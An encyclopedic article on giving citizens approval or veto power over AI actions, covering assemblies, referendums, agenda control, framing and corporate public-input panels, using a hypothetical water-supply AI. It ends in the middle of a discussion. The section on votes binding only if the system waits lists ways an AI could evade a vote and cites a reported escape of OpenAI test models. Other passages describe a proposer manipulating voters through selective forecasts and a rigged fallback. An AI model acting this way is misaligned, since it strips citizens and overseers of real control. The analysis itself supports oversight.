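# Citizen approval and veto of AI actions: assemblies, referendums and resistance to manipulation

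## What it means for citizens to approve or veto an AI system's actions

Citizen approval of AI actions means that an AI system may take certain steps only if ordinary citizens agree, or must drop them if citizens object. The citizens may be the whole electorate, voting in a referendum, or a small group chosen by lot that studies the matter before deciding. Both methods are older than AI, and since 2023 some AI companies have consulted panels of citizens about their models. In 2026, advocates sought a larger role for citizens. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argued that an assembly independent of AI companies and national governments could slow the technology's development, and the campaign Citizens' Track on AI aims to make community assemblies central to international AI governance.

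Those proposals concern how companies build AI and how fast. A narrower question is whether citizens can control what a running system does when the system or its operators write the plan and argue for it. The proposer is whoever draws up the action or policy that goes to the citizens.

Suppose an AI system runs a city's water supply, forecasting demand and controlling the pumps and valves. When the city declares a shortage, the current rule cuts every household's supply by 20%. The system proposes a graduated rule instead, which would cut light users' supply by 10% and heavy users' by up to 40%. The change would benefit some residents and hurt others, and the system has nearly all the information about the reservoirs and pipes.

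Ovadya, Thorburn and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Democracy Levels for AI*, see a stronger moral case for public decision where a choice burdens outsiders, where those people cannot easily opt out, and where the stakes justify the expense of asking them. Decisions about water in a drought meet all three conditions, since a household cannot switch to another supply. Ovadya and colleagues count decisions by AI systems with a significant role in large utilities among the plausible candidates for public decision. They note that some state-owned water businesses in Australia already use citizens' juries to make long-term business decisions.

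### Who votes, and what happens after a no

A referendum is a vote of the whole electorate on a stated question. A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen by lot to mirror the population, who hear evidence, discuss it and then recommend or decide. Selection by lot is called sortition, and the OECD describes its modern form as having two stages. Organisers first invite a very large number of people picked at random. They then draw lots again among those who volunteer, so that the members broadly resemble the public. The second draw can correct for traits that organisers record, such as age and region, but it cannot fully correct for the bias that comes from choosing only among volunteers.

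Assemblies mostly develop recommendations rather than vote on a finished text. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* describes members who spend significant time learning and look for common ground. The OECD separates deliberation from debate, in which each side tries to win, and treats voting as an intermediate step or a last resort when members cannot agree. Asking an assembly to answer yes or no to the water system's plan is therefore unusual. A proposer that argues for its plan in front of the members also brings debate into a body that organisers designed for deliberation.

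The fallback is what happens to the water if the residents vote no. The literature also calls it the status quo or the reversion point. In the imagined city, it may be the equal 20% cut. But if the present rule expires in June and leaves the operators with only rotating shut-offs, district by district, then the fallback is shut-offs. A resident who votes is choosing between the plan and the fallback, even if she would have liked another plan better.

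### Approval and veto

An approval rule requires citizens' consent before an action is taken, while a veto rule lets the action go ahead unless citizens stop it. Switzerland uses both. Constitutional amendments need approval: according to Swissinfo's *Referendum*, the electorate has the final say whenever parliament decides to amend the constitution. Ordinary laws are subject to veto. Under Article 141 of the constitution, reproduced in International IDEA's *Legal provisions for optional referendums at national level*, a law stands without a national vote unless 50,000 voters or any eight cantons demand one within 100 days of its official publication.

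If citizens do nothing, an action that needs their approval is blocked, while one they can only veto goes ahead. To use a veto, they have to notice the action, understand it and organise before the deadline. That may be manageable when a parliament passes a modest number of laws. But if an AI system changes hundreds of settings in a water network each week, residents could miss many of the changes even if none were hidden. Requiring approval protects them better against a high volume of actions, but it causes delays, and nobody can wait for a ballot when a water main bursts. Ovadya and colleagues list emergencies among the reasons for an organisation to hand over less power, but add that procedures set in advance can handle urgent situations that recur.

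The chance of a veto also depends on whether people vote before or after the action takes effect. In a passage quoted by International IDEA, the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, noted that the Swiss procedure suspends the law. It reasoned that this helps opponents, because voters more readily oppose a law that is not yet in force than one they have seen applied. A proposer that may act first and face objections later therefore has an advantage. Residents who have lived through a dry summer under the graduated rule arguably know more about it than those who have only read a leaflet. But if the utility has refitted its valves by then, residents are voting on whether to undo that work.

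### An action, a class of actions, or a rule

Citizens can vote on a single action, such as the system's plan to cut supply to the northern district by 30% tonight, or on a class of actions, such as every cut above 15% to any household. They can also vote on a standing rule, such as the graduated formula itself, which the system then applies without another vote.

Voters who approve a single action know exactly what it is, but a city could put only a tiny share of the system's actions to a vote. Approving a class of actions keeps the ballots few, but someone must decide which actions belong to the class. If the system decides, it can split one cut of 20% into two of 10% and stay below the threshold. A standing rule requires the least attention from voters and leaves the most to interpretation. "Heavy user", for example, may be defined by litres per household or litres per person, and a family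 of seven could qualify under the first definition but not the second.

A body can have power over one kind of decision without having it over another. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, reviews the company's decisions about individual posts and also makes broader policy recommendations. Ovadya and colleagues place its rulings on posts near the top of their scale for the power Meta has handed over, though within a very small remit. They place its policy recommendations near the bottom because these are only advisory. They also rate the Board low on representing the public. Power can be limited in time as well under their scheme, so a set of rules might bind for two years, or until a model passes a particular test. For the water system, an expiry date would require the formula to be put to the residents again, provided that they can live with the fallback that applies on that date.

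### Five roles in a decision

The framework that Ovadya and colleagues propose, which they call Democracy Levels, starts from an authority that decides alone, such as a company or a regulator, and asks how much of the decision it has passed to a democratic process. They distinguish five roles:

- informing the decision
- specifying the options
- making the decision
- initiating the process, that is, determining when a vote or an assembly takes place
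- governing the process itself, which they call metagovernance: setting the rules under which all the rest happens

Each level from 1 to 5 gives citizens one more role. The paper's running example is a set of rules on persuasion by an AI system. The right-hand column below applies the levels to the water supply instead.

| Level | What the citizens' process does | In the imagined city |
|---|---|---|
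| 0 | Nothing; the authority decides alone | The operators adopt the graduated cut |
| 1 | Informs the authority, which picks the moment and the question | A residents' panel gives advice and the operators write the rule |
| 2 | Produces a complete decision that takes effect by default, unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a procedure set beforehand | The panel writes the rule and the operators can override it |
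| 3 | Makes a binding decision within its remit, if the decision is feasible | The panel writes the rule and the operators must apply it |
| 4 | Starts automatically when a preset condition occurs | Every declared shortage triggers a new panel |
| 5 | Controls when and how such processes run, under checks and balances | Residents' bodies decide what goes to a panel and how it votes |

A body that votes yes or no on text written by the AI system does not fit any level in this table. It makes the decision, which is what level 3 adds, but does not specify the options, which is what level 2 adds. The ladder is based on the assumption that citizens draft options before they decide on them. At level 2 citizens draft and the authority may veto, whereas in the water case the AI system drafts and citizens may veto.

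The residents could hold a binding vote while the proposer keeps the other four roles. The system supplies the forecasts, drafts the graduated rule with no alternative, and calls the vote in a wet spring, when few people are thinking about drought. Its operators have already set the quorum and the ballot wording. The residents could still block any plan they like less than the fallback, but they could not get a plan they like better than the one on the ballot.

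Ovadya and colleagues recommend having an outside organisation run the process, much as a polling firm runs a survey, because this separation can help prevent fraud. The safeguard is partial. The organisation can draw lots fairly and count votes honestly, but the proposer still writes the question unless the organisation's mandate covers that too.

### Framing, persuasion and agenda control

A proposer can raise the chance of a yes vote in several ways, including how they describe the question. A framing effect is a change in people's choices caused by the description when the substance stays the same or nearly so. For example, the ballot paper could say that light users "keep 90% of their normal supply" or that they "lose 10%". Both wordings describe the same number of litres, so if more residents vote yes on the first, the difference is a framing effect.

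Persuasion changes what voters believe or want by giving them arguments, facts or appeals. For example, the system might publish records showing that the hill districts had no water pressure for nine days under the equal cut in the last drought. The records would give a resident who thought the equal cut was fair a reason to change her mind.

Agenda control is power over which options people vote on, in what order, and what happens if they vote no. Suppose a resident likes the equal cut best, the graduated cut second and rotating shut-offs least, and is asked to approve the graduated cut. If rejecting it keeps the equal cut in place, she votes no. If the proposer has let the old rule expire, so that rejecting it leads to shut-offs, she votes yes. Her vote changes even though she has received no message and her opinion of the graduated cut is the same.

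### Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion, but they have not agreed on a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into three rough groups. In the first, manipulation bypasses or undermines the target's reasoning, often because the influence is hidden. In the second, the manipulator tricks the target by passing off bad reasons as good ones or inducing a faulty belief or emotion. In the third, manipulation is pressure that falls short of force.

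The families classify the same conduct differently. Suppose the operators send every household accurate forecasts, but only those that favour the graduated rule, and nobody outside the utility could easily learn that others exist. A theorist of hidden influence will probably call this manipulation, and so will a theorist of trickery if the selection leaves residents with a false picture. It involves no pressure. Now suppose the operators announce openly that districts which vote no will wait longer for repairs. This puts pressure on residents without hiding anything or saying anything false. Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure could cover both cases, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this leaves open what the two have in common.

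Adherents of the trickery view also disagree about whether the manipulator must regard a reason as bad or the reason must actually be bad. This matters in practice when an AI system makes the proposal, because an inspector can check a message against the reservoir data, but it is much harder to establish what the system "regards" as a bad reason. Some would deny that a machine can regard a reason as bad at all.

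It is contested whether a proposer does wrong by choosing the ballot wording that helps their side, since the ballot must use some wording. In reply, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers cannot avoid bumping into one another, but this does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out through the closing doors.

Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, distinguishes psychological manipulation, which works on the target's state of mind, from situational manipulation, which changes the target's circumstances. His examples of the second include a form of agenda control, in which a chairperson arranges a series of votes to get the result he favours. Noggle argues that if such tactics are manipulative in themselves, they remain so when politicians use them openly. If he is right, transparency is a better remedy for selective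 forecasts than for a rigged fallback, because the resident who faces shut-offs may know exactly what the proposer has done and still have to vote yes.

A working definition that covers these cases is that manipulation steers a decision by bypassing or exploiting voters' judgement, for example through deception, selective disclosure or a rigged set of options. This definition will not settle every case. Ovadya and colleagues ask how well a process can withstand manipulation and, separately, how well it can withstand false claims of manipulation, which a losing side has a strong incentive to make.

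### The vote binds only if the system waits

Every arrangement described so far requires the system to submit the action and wait for the result. The system can fail to do so without misleading any voters. It may class a change as routine and never submit it, act while officials are still counting, apply a formula that differs from the text on the ballot, or reach a rejected result through a series of small adjustments. A city cannot assume that the system will comply. According to the Eunews opinion article *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), OpenAI models under test in 2026 broke out of their environment, reached the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

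Ovadya and colleagues therefore distinguish an authority's commitment to follow a democratic decision from its ability to bind itself legally and technically. The city council could pass an ordinance that forbids the operators to apply an unapproved rule. Engineers could also build the valve controllers to reject any new shortage formula until an election office confirms the vote count, using equipment that the AI system cannot reach.

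Even then, a decision at level 3 of the framework binds only if it is feasible, as determined by a procedure agreed in advance. In the imagined city, the obvious source of an engineering opinion on feasibility is the AI system itself. If residents reject the graduated cut and the system then reports that the pipes cannot deliver an equal one, the city needs its own engineers to check that claim.

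## Citizen panels and votes on AI, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, companies and public bodies asked several thousand people how AI systems should behave. The organisers kept the final decision, and no citizen panel is known to have bound a company or a government on what an AI system may do. No panel faced the situation in the imagined city, where citizens can stop an action that an AI system proposes. The panels do offer evidence of how much an answer depends on who prepares the question and processes the replies.

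### Rules for a chatbot from 1,000 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public input into technology, invited about 1,000 American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's short statements. They cast about 34 votes each, so a typical participant voted on roughly 3% of the statements.

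Anthropic wanted the rules for training. In its method, Constitutional AI, a grader model compares two possible responses to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a written principle, and training steers the new model towards such responses. Anthropic calls the list of principles a constitution. To turn public statements into one, the organisers made several choices:

1. They recruited a sample meant to match the population on age, gender, income and geography, but admitted only people who said they had recently discussed and read about generative AI. In pilots without this filter, confused participants submitted off-topic statements.
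2. They supplied 21 example statements, some drawn from Anthropic's own constitution.
3. The Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated the entries. It removed hateful, duplicate, irrelevant and technically infeasible statements, along with those about product features, which left 275.
4. Polis identified two groups of participants with different opinions. The organisers kept only statements that had enough support within both groups.
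5. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions of the form "Choose the response that is more X".

Requiring support within both groups gave each group a veto. A statement that put the common good above individual rights failed, and so did one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. The public constitution therefore did not address that conflict, and the model's behaviour in such cases depended on the rest of its training.

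About half of the concepts and values in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one small model on each constitution. The two performed equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who used them found them about equally helpful and harmless. The public model showed less stereotype bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, though Anthropic describes the difference as small. Anthropic used the same training prompts for both models and later called this a likely mistake, because some principles the public had voted for may not have been relevant to any of those prompts and so may have had little effect.

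*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), the paper on the project, presents the resulting research model as the first language model, to its authors' knowledge, that developers had fine-tuned on collectively sourced public input. Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a small internal team at Anthropic wrote the new constitution for Claude published in January 2026, with input from the model and a handful of outside experts.

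### Deliberative polls for Meta and other companies

Polis let participants read one another's statements but not discuss them, while Meta's Community Forums allowed discussion. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran the forums on AI as Deliberative Polls, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the late 1980s. Organisers survey a sample of the public, let them discuss the issues, and then survey them again to see which opinions have changed.

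| Date | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Principles for how generative AI engages with users |
| October 2024 | 887 in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa | How AI agents should provide proactive, personalised experiences, and how agents and users should interact |
| November 2025 | 503 in the United States and India | Product and policy decisions about AI agents that involve difficult trade-offs |

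The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024) covers the 2023 forum. According to Social Media Today, the results Meta highlighted included the finding that a majority in each country thought AI had had a positive impact. This finding describes opinion and does not commit Meta to anything.

The wording of the 2024 questions, reproduced in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025), limited what participants could reject. Participants discussed "how should AI agents provide proactive, personalized experiences for users?" An AI agent is a system that takes actions on a person's behalf. The question assumes that agents will act proactively and use personal information to do so. Participants could ask for safeguards, but anyone who wanted no such agents had to reject the question's premise.

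The 2025 round involved Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as well as Meta, according to Stanford CDDRL, the university centre that houses the lab. In its announcement, *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab promised feedback on questions the AI industry was already considering. Involving several companies makes it harder for one of them to tailor the agenda to its own product, but it does not help on questions where they all have the same interest, such as how much agents should be allowed to do without asking. As of May 2026, the lab's list of AI deliberations included no later industry-wide round.

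### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sets out how its models should behave in its Model Spec. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four candidate responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices, rather than commenting on the Spec itself. OpenAI had chosen prompts for which people may reasonably disagree about the best response.

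OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The model's earlier training included data on human preferences, which OpenAI acknowledges probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec's text, which makes the 80% figure weaker support for the Spec.

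An AI system also helped draft the amendments. In one procedure, a reasoning model examined the disagreements, proposed changes to the Spec, and used the ranker to find which changes increased agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher wrote the proposals and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some changes, deferred others, and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. The first procedure is close to the imagined city's arrangement, since an AI system proposed rules and people accepted or refused them. But those people worked for OpenAI, and the company did not ask the participants to confirm the final proposals.

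OpenAI had some reason not to adopt the participants' preferences directly. They had judged single conversations without considering how a permissive rule might work across a whole platform, where it could, for example, enable large-scale political manipulation. But a company that can override the public for such reasons also decides when those reasons apply. OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the rules that take precedence.

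### What became of the answers

Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) describes the 2023 forum as complementing input from experts, academics and other stakeholders. Kris Rose, then at Meta, told the news site Democracy Technologies that the company was still working out how best to bring such input into its system. After leaving Meta, Rose (2026) wrote in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that many of the early initiatives were seen as "nice to have" and were easily kept apart from core governance. Landemore, who advised OpenAI's 2023 grant programme for democratic inputs, is similarly critical. The programme funded 10 teams out of nearly 1,000 applicants, and Landemore says it never came close to the scale that the company's reach could support. Both writers want more public participation, so they may judge the pilots harshly, but the companies'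 own descriptions of the panels as advisory support their criticism.

Lazar and Pascal (2023) explain in *AGI and Democracy* why such exercises remain weak. They write that "Democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control", because whoever accepts the inputs also controls the agenda and decides where they are welcome. They expect the public interest to conflict with investors' returns at many points, such as the choice of training data, and expect the returns to take priority. None of the company panels tested this prediction on a question that could have cost the company much money. Meta could have kept building proactive agents even if participants in the 2024 forum had rejected them outright.

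Public bodies have also kept the power to decide. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports on a panel of around 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states, which discussed AI among many other subjects. After three sessions over three months, the panel gave the European Commission 23 recommendations, which the Commission said would inform its work on democratic resilience. In the United States, Rose lists the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI, the Utah Common Ground Panels on AI and Engaged California among efforts to bring public views into policy.

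### AI candidates on the ballot

Election candidates came nearest to putting an AI system's own proposals to a public vote. In the British general election of July 2024, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton Pavilion as "AI Steve". Residents could discuss policy with a chatbot of that name, which would turn their ideas into proposals for local volunteers to score. Endacott promised to follow the outcome in parliament. He received 179 votes and came last. In Colombia, the Gaitana candidacy put an AI persona before voters in 2026.

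These elections gave binding results on who would take a seat, but not on any proposal. A Brighton resident might have liked every policy the chatbot drafted and still preferred a candidate from a large party, or disliked them all and voted for Endacott as a joke. In the part of the scheme closest to citizen approval, volunteers score the chatbot's drafts and a legislator obeys the scores. This never operated in parliament because Endacott lost.

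### A global assembly on the pace of AI

In their September 2026 proposal for a global assembly, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, compare the AI race to a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. They all prefer the stag, and a hunter goes after a hare only when he doubts the others. Landemore and Tang think that AI companies and governments would likewise prefer a shared slowdown to a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, but that they fear their rivals will not slow down.

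A hypothetical example shows what an assembly could add. Suppose two companies each gain 4 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and the racer gets 3. If a company thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, it can expect 4*p* from slowing down and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, from racing. Slowing down is better when *p* is above two thirds. Credible evidence that the rival is slowing down is therefore enough to persuade each company to slow down without force.

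The argument depends on the payoff for racing alone. If that is 5 instead of 3, racing yields 3*p* + 2, which exceeds 4*p* at every possible value of *p*. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so reassurance doesn't change the better choice. A government that expects a decisive military advantage from a lead may see its position this way. Landemore and Tang disagree because they think the leader could be ruined too, but they still have to convince the people who expect to win.

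Landemore and Tang say that assurance requires verification and a witness all parties believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. But if the companies hire the evaluators and define the risk thresholds, a rival government has little reason to trust the findings. The proposed assembly would therefore be independent of both companies and states. Its members could hardly inspect a frontier model themselves, though, so the reliability of their assurances would depend on the evaluators' access and honesty.

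In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) argued for random selection. Landemore built on that work in August 2026 with a three-tier plan. AI companies would first use their chatbots to consult the public worldwide and produce a draft constitution for AI within months. Citizens would then test and revise the draft in online discussions. Finally, local and national assemblies, combined with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the text. The result would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners invoke.

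### A council that chooses model constitutions

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans that would select three constitutions for AI models. Members would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing on AI. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train a model on one of the three constitutions. Companies could refuse and give up the contracts, but Frazier expects few to do so.

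The council would initially choose among constitutions written by others. AI companies, research organisations and universities could submit them, as could members of the public who gathered 100,000 electronic signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would screen submissions for missing components and undue risks. Experts from government and industry would compile the briefing materials, and the Center would probably play a central role in that work. The Center could also recall the council and suggest amendments if AI capabilities changed.

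Frazier says that the Center would not select constitutions, but screening them comes close to selecting them. If the Center judges an unusually strict text technically unsound, the council cannot adopt it. The signature route is a partial safeguard because it lets people outside the industry put an option on the list. Later councils could also amend the constitutions they inherit, which would give citizens some power over the text. Frazier's sketch does not provide for a vote of "none of these", so a council that disliked every text that passed the screen would still have to adopt the least bad one.

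One Project's *How to Make AI* goes further and calls for assemblies with the authority to set binding goals and constraints. Frazier's version has the practical advantage of using the government's existing power to choose its suppliers.

### Which tasks suit an assembly

Citizens' assemblies are well suited to setting values and deciding how much risk a society should accept. In France's Citizens' Convention on Climate, for example, 150 members spent seven weekends turning a national emissions target into policies while considering who would bear the burden. Residents in the imagined city could likewise decide whether hospitals get water before farms in a drought and how large a cut any household should have to accept.

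They are badly placed to diagnose an incident. If pressure collapses across the northern district at two in the morning, engineers need to find out quickly whether a burst main, a faulty sensor or an intruder in the control system caused it. This takes specialist knowledge, and sharing the details with 150 people could expose a weakness before anyone has repaired it.

An assembly also cannot direct the emergency response, but it can set limits beforehand. It might allow operators to shut off a district for six hours without a vote, then require them to restore it or seek approval. After the emergency, the assembly can review whether the operators stayed within those limits, but only if it has records that neither they nor the AI system can edit.

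The division is less clear in practice, because values leave at least as much to interpretation as standing rules do. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, but OpenAI says this line could lead to different rankings of the same responses. An assembly that votes for "fair cuts" and leaves the AI system to define fairness has delegated most of the decision. Its members would do better to decide a set of worked cases, such as the family of seven, and see how the system applies the rule to new ones.

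### How many decisions citizens can take

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that roughly 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. If each took one action an hour that somebody might object to, together they would take 720,000 a day and about 65 million in 90 days. The EU panel needed about that long to produce 23 recommendations, or one for every 2.8 million actions. The hourly rate is an assumption, but even a rate a thousand times lower would leave about 65,000 actions to consider over the same period. Referendums are no faster, since even Swiss voters have only about four national voting days a year.

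If a filter sent citizens only one action in a million, they would face 65 cases in three months, nearly three times the number of recommendations the EU panel made. Choosing those 65 cases would then matter more than voting on them, and an AI system would probably have to do the choosing, because people cannot read 65 million records.

Citizens can therefore vote on standing rules, on which classes of action require human permission, on spending limits and expiry dates, and on a few large, slow actions such as building a desalination plant. They can also review samples of past conduct. If auditors draw 300 of the 65 million actions at random and find no breach, they can be 95% confident that breaches make up less than about 1% of the total, which could still mean up to 650,000 breaches. To lower that limit to one in a million, they would have to examine about three million actions without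 finding one. Random review is good at exposing habits but is likely to miss a single disastrous act. To guard against such acts, the city needs alarms, hard limits in the equipment and a way for affected residents to complain.

Advocates of assemblies have two answers to the objection that assemblies are too slow. DemocracyNext suggests that deliberation may be a way to slow things down intentionally, just enough to reach legitimate and safe decisions. That is persuasive for the release of a new model, which a company can postpone by three months, but it does not help with a pump that needs adjusting every few minutes. The other answer is to consult people faster. Landemore notes that in 2025 an AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. AI has made it much quicker to collect opinions, but people interviewed separately do not hear one another's reasons.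 Landemore accepts this limit, which is why the plan of August 2026 adds slower stages of discussion among citizens.

Lazar and Pascal think it cannot work to have an AI system act by itself most of the time and call on people only at critical moments, as some propose. Citing decades of research on automation, they predict that people will fail to use the controls designers have given them. Residents who have approved 40 harmless adjustments in a row may well approve the next one without reading it. This risk favours holding fewer votes on broader rules, so that each vote still gets attention.

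### Whether citizens can understand what they approve

Even with enough time, voters may be unable to judge what they are approving. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government rest on an unstated assumption of "cognitive comparability", meaning that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar cognitive architectures. For John Rawls, political power is legitimate only if reasons accessible to all citizens can justify it. For Philip Pettit, people are free only if they effectively control anyone who could arbitrarily interfere with them, which requires them to recognise such interference. Legislatures can delegate power to a central bank because they can monitor it, assess its performance and take the power back.

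Rost asks what would happen under a superintelligence, whose reasoning citizens could not follow and which would understand them far better than they understood it. The criteria are legitimacy, accountability, correctability, freedom from domination, limits on the system's scope, and institutional resilience, and Rost finds structural failures on four of the six. Rost thinks better institutions might repair the failures of scope and resilience, but that new political theory would be needed to address permanent domination by a superior agent and decisions made for reasons citizens cannot understand. The safeguards would also weaken together, because each relies on the same human capacity for oversight.

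Rost's example is an AI system with binding authority over people, whereas citizens with a veto keep that authority. A resident who cannot follow a plan can still refuse it, but this power matters less if she also depends on the system to learn what would happen if she refused. She may approve whatever it recommends because she fears an outcome she cannot check, or reject a plan that would have helped her. Present systems fall short of the case Rost describes, but the same problem can already arise wherever one side has most of the data and does most of the analysis.

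One reply is that citizens can judge results without understanding the reasoning behind them. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do, and Rost notes that on this view citizens need only assess its track record. Residents know, for example, whether they had water last August. Rost objects that citizens must still be able to evaluate performance independently. They can do this for repeated decisions with visible and fairly quick results, but the effects of emptying a reservoir or draining an aquifer may appear only after 20 years, when it is too late to reverse them. A good record on small matters is also weak evidence about a system that might behave differently when the stakes are high.

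Another reply is to rely on independent experts. Rose proposes that the public define values and priorities while experts handle the technical work. Citizens already depend on engineers and doctors in this way. But the experts must be able to check the system. Rost cites research in which weaker supervisors could partly oversee stronger models, which offers some hope but no guarantee. Checking a proposal can also be easier than inventing one. An engineer who could not have devised the graduated rule may still find that it leaves a dialysis clinic without water pressure. The experts' independence matters as much as their skill, and a city has no independent expert to consult if its only hydraulic model belongs to the AI system's supplier.

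Landemore replies that a group of people who think differently can outperform even very capable individual experts because its members pool what they know. Rost answers that this argument assumes a shared human way of thinking and may not extend to a different kind of system. Whether an assembly could outperform a superintelligence remains open, but an assembly with a veto only needs to notice when a plan is bad for the people it represents. A night-shift nurse or a tenth-floor tenant, for example, may know something about water use that the operators never recorded.

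The advantage shrinks if everyone learns about the plan from the same source. Condorcet's jury theorem, an older argument for majority rule, illustrates this. If 151 members vote independently and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right about 89% of the time. If a misleading briefing lowers each member's chance to 45%, the majority is right only about 11% of the time, and adding members lowers that figure further.

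## How the order of votes decided a flying club's choice of aircraft

Well-informed people who vote honestly can still reach different decisions depending on the order of the questions. In the 1970s Michael Levine and Charles Plott, professors at the California Institute of Technology, applied this idea to a large flying club they both belonged to. They designed the agenda the club used to choose its aircraft, and they also studied agendas in the laboratory.

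The club had to decide the size and composition of its fleet by majority vote at a single meeting. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) reports that earlier discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred. Members disagreed strongly about those that remained. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda.

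No meeting can compare a few hundred fleets two at a time, since 300 fleets make 44,850 pairs. But nine yes-or-no questions can narrow 300 fleets to one if each question removes about half of those left. Whoever writes the questions therefore decides which fleets compete with each other and which drop out early.

Levine and Plott (1975), in *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions*, claimed that the way an agenda groups the options has a major influence on what a group chooses, and that this influence is systematic enough to model mathematically. They offered the club's decision as an application of their theory. The decision alone is weak evidence, because the same members never voted under a different agenda, and because the people who reported the result had designed both the agenda and the theory. Experiments can repeat a decision under several agendas, and Plott and Levine concluded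 from theirs that the club's decision "cannot be dismissed as accidental". They claimed only that an agenda can control a group's decision within some range of circumstances, and they did not yet know the limits of that range.

### How a voting cycle works

Suppose three voters must choose among A, B and C, and rank them as follows:

- Voter 1 prefers A to B and B to C.
- Voter 2 prefers B to C and C to A.
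- Voter 3 prefers C to A and A to B.

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each option therefore beats one rival by two votes to one and loses to the other. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent.

A chairperson who wants A can put B against C first. B wins, and A then beats B. If she wants B, she starts with C against A, so that C wins and then loses to B. If she wants C, she starts with A against B, so that A wins and then loses to C. In each case, the first vote eliminates the one option that could defeat her favourite.

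This works if the chairperson knows the voters' rankings and people vote sincerely, supporting the option they prefer in each vote without considering later votes. If voter 2 actually prefers B to A and A to C, A beats both rivals and wins whatever the order of pairwise votes, as long as people vote sincerely. Social choice theorists call such an option a Condorcet winner. A chairperson who wanted C and had misjudged voter 2 would put A against B first, expecting C to beat the winner, but A would win both votes.

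### Questions that group several options

Even a Condorcet winner can lose if the questions on the agenda group the options. For example, a club with 11 members might have to choose between small aircraft, large aircraft and a mixture.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Small | Mixed | Large |
| 3 | Mixed | Small | Large |
| 4 | Large | Mixed | Small |

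The mixed fleet would beat either alternative by 7 votes to 4. Suppose the chairperson first asks whether the fleet should include any large aircraft, and members vote for the side that contains their favourite. Seven vote yes, and the mixed fleet then beats the all-large fleet.

If she instead first asks whether all the aircraft should be the same size, the eight members who want all small or all large aircraft say yes, which eliminates the mixed fleet. In the second vote, small beats large by 7 to 4. The club gets small aircraft, although seven of its 11 members would have preferred the mixed fleet. Both opening questions sound reasonable, and a member who had seen only one of them would have little reason to object.

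The result also depends on the rule of thumb that members use to judge a group of options. If they vote to avoid the outcome they like least, all 11 reject a fleet of one size, because that group includes everybody's last choice. If they compare averages, the strength of their preferences matters. A member who values small aircraft at 10, a mixed fleet at 4 and large aircraft at 0 gets an average of 5 from the one-size group and votes for it. If she values a mixed fleet at 6, she votes against it. The chairperson therefore needs to know how members reason as well as what they want, and AI models of individual voters might help her estimate both.

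### Whether discussion weakens the agenda

The early experiments severely restricted conversation among committee members. Several theories suggested that the agenda would matter less if people could talk. In the 11-member club, for example, the four who want large aircraft end up with small aircraft, their last choice, if they vote for a fleet of one size. If they learned in conversation that the three supporters of the mixture prefer small aircraft to large, they could vote for the mixture at the first question and get it.

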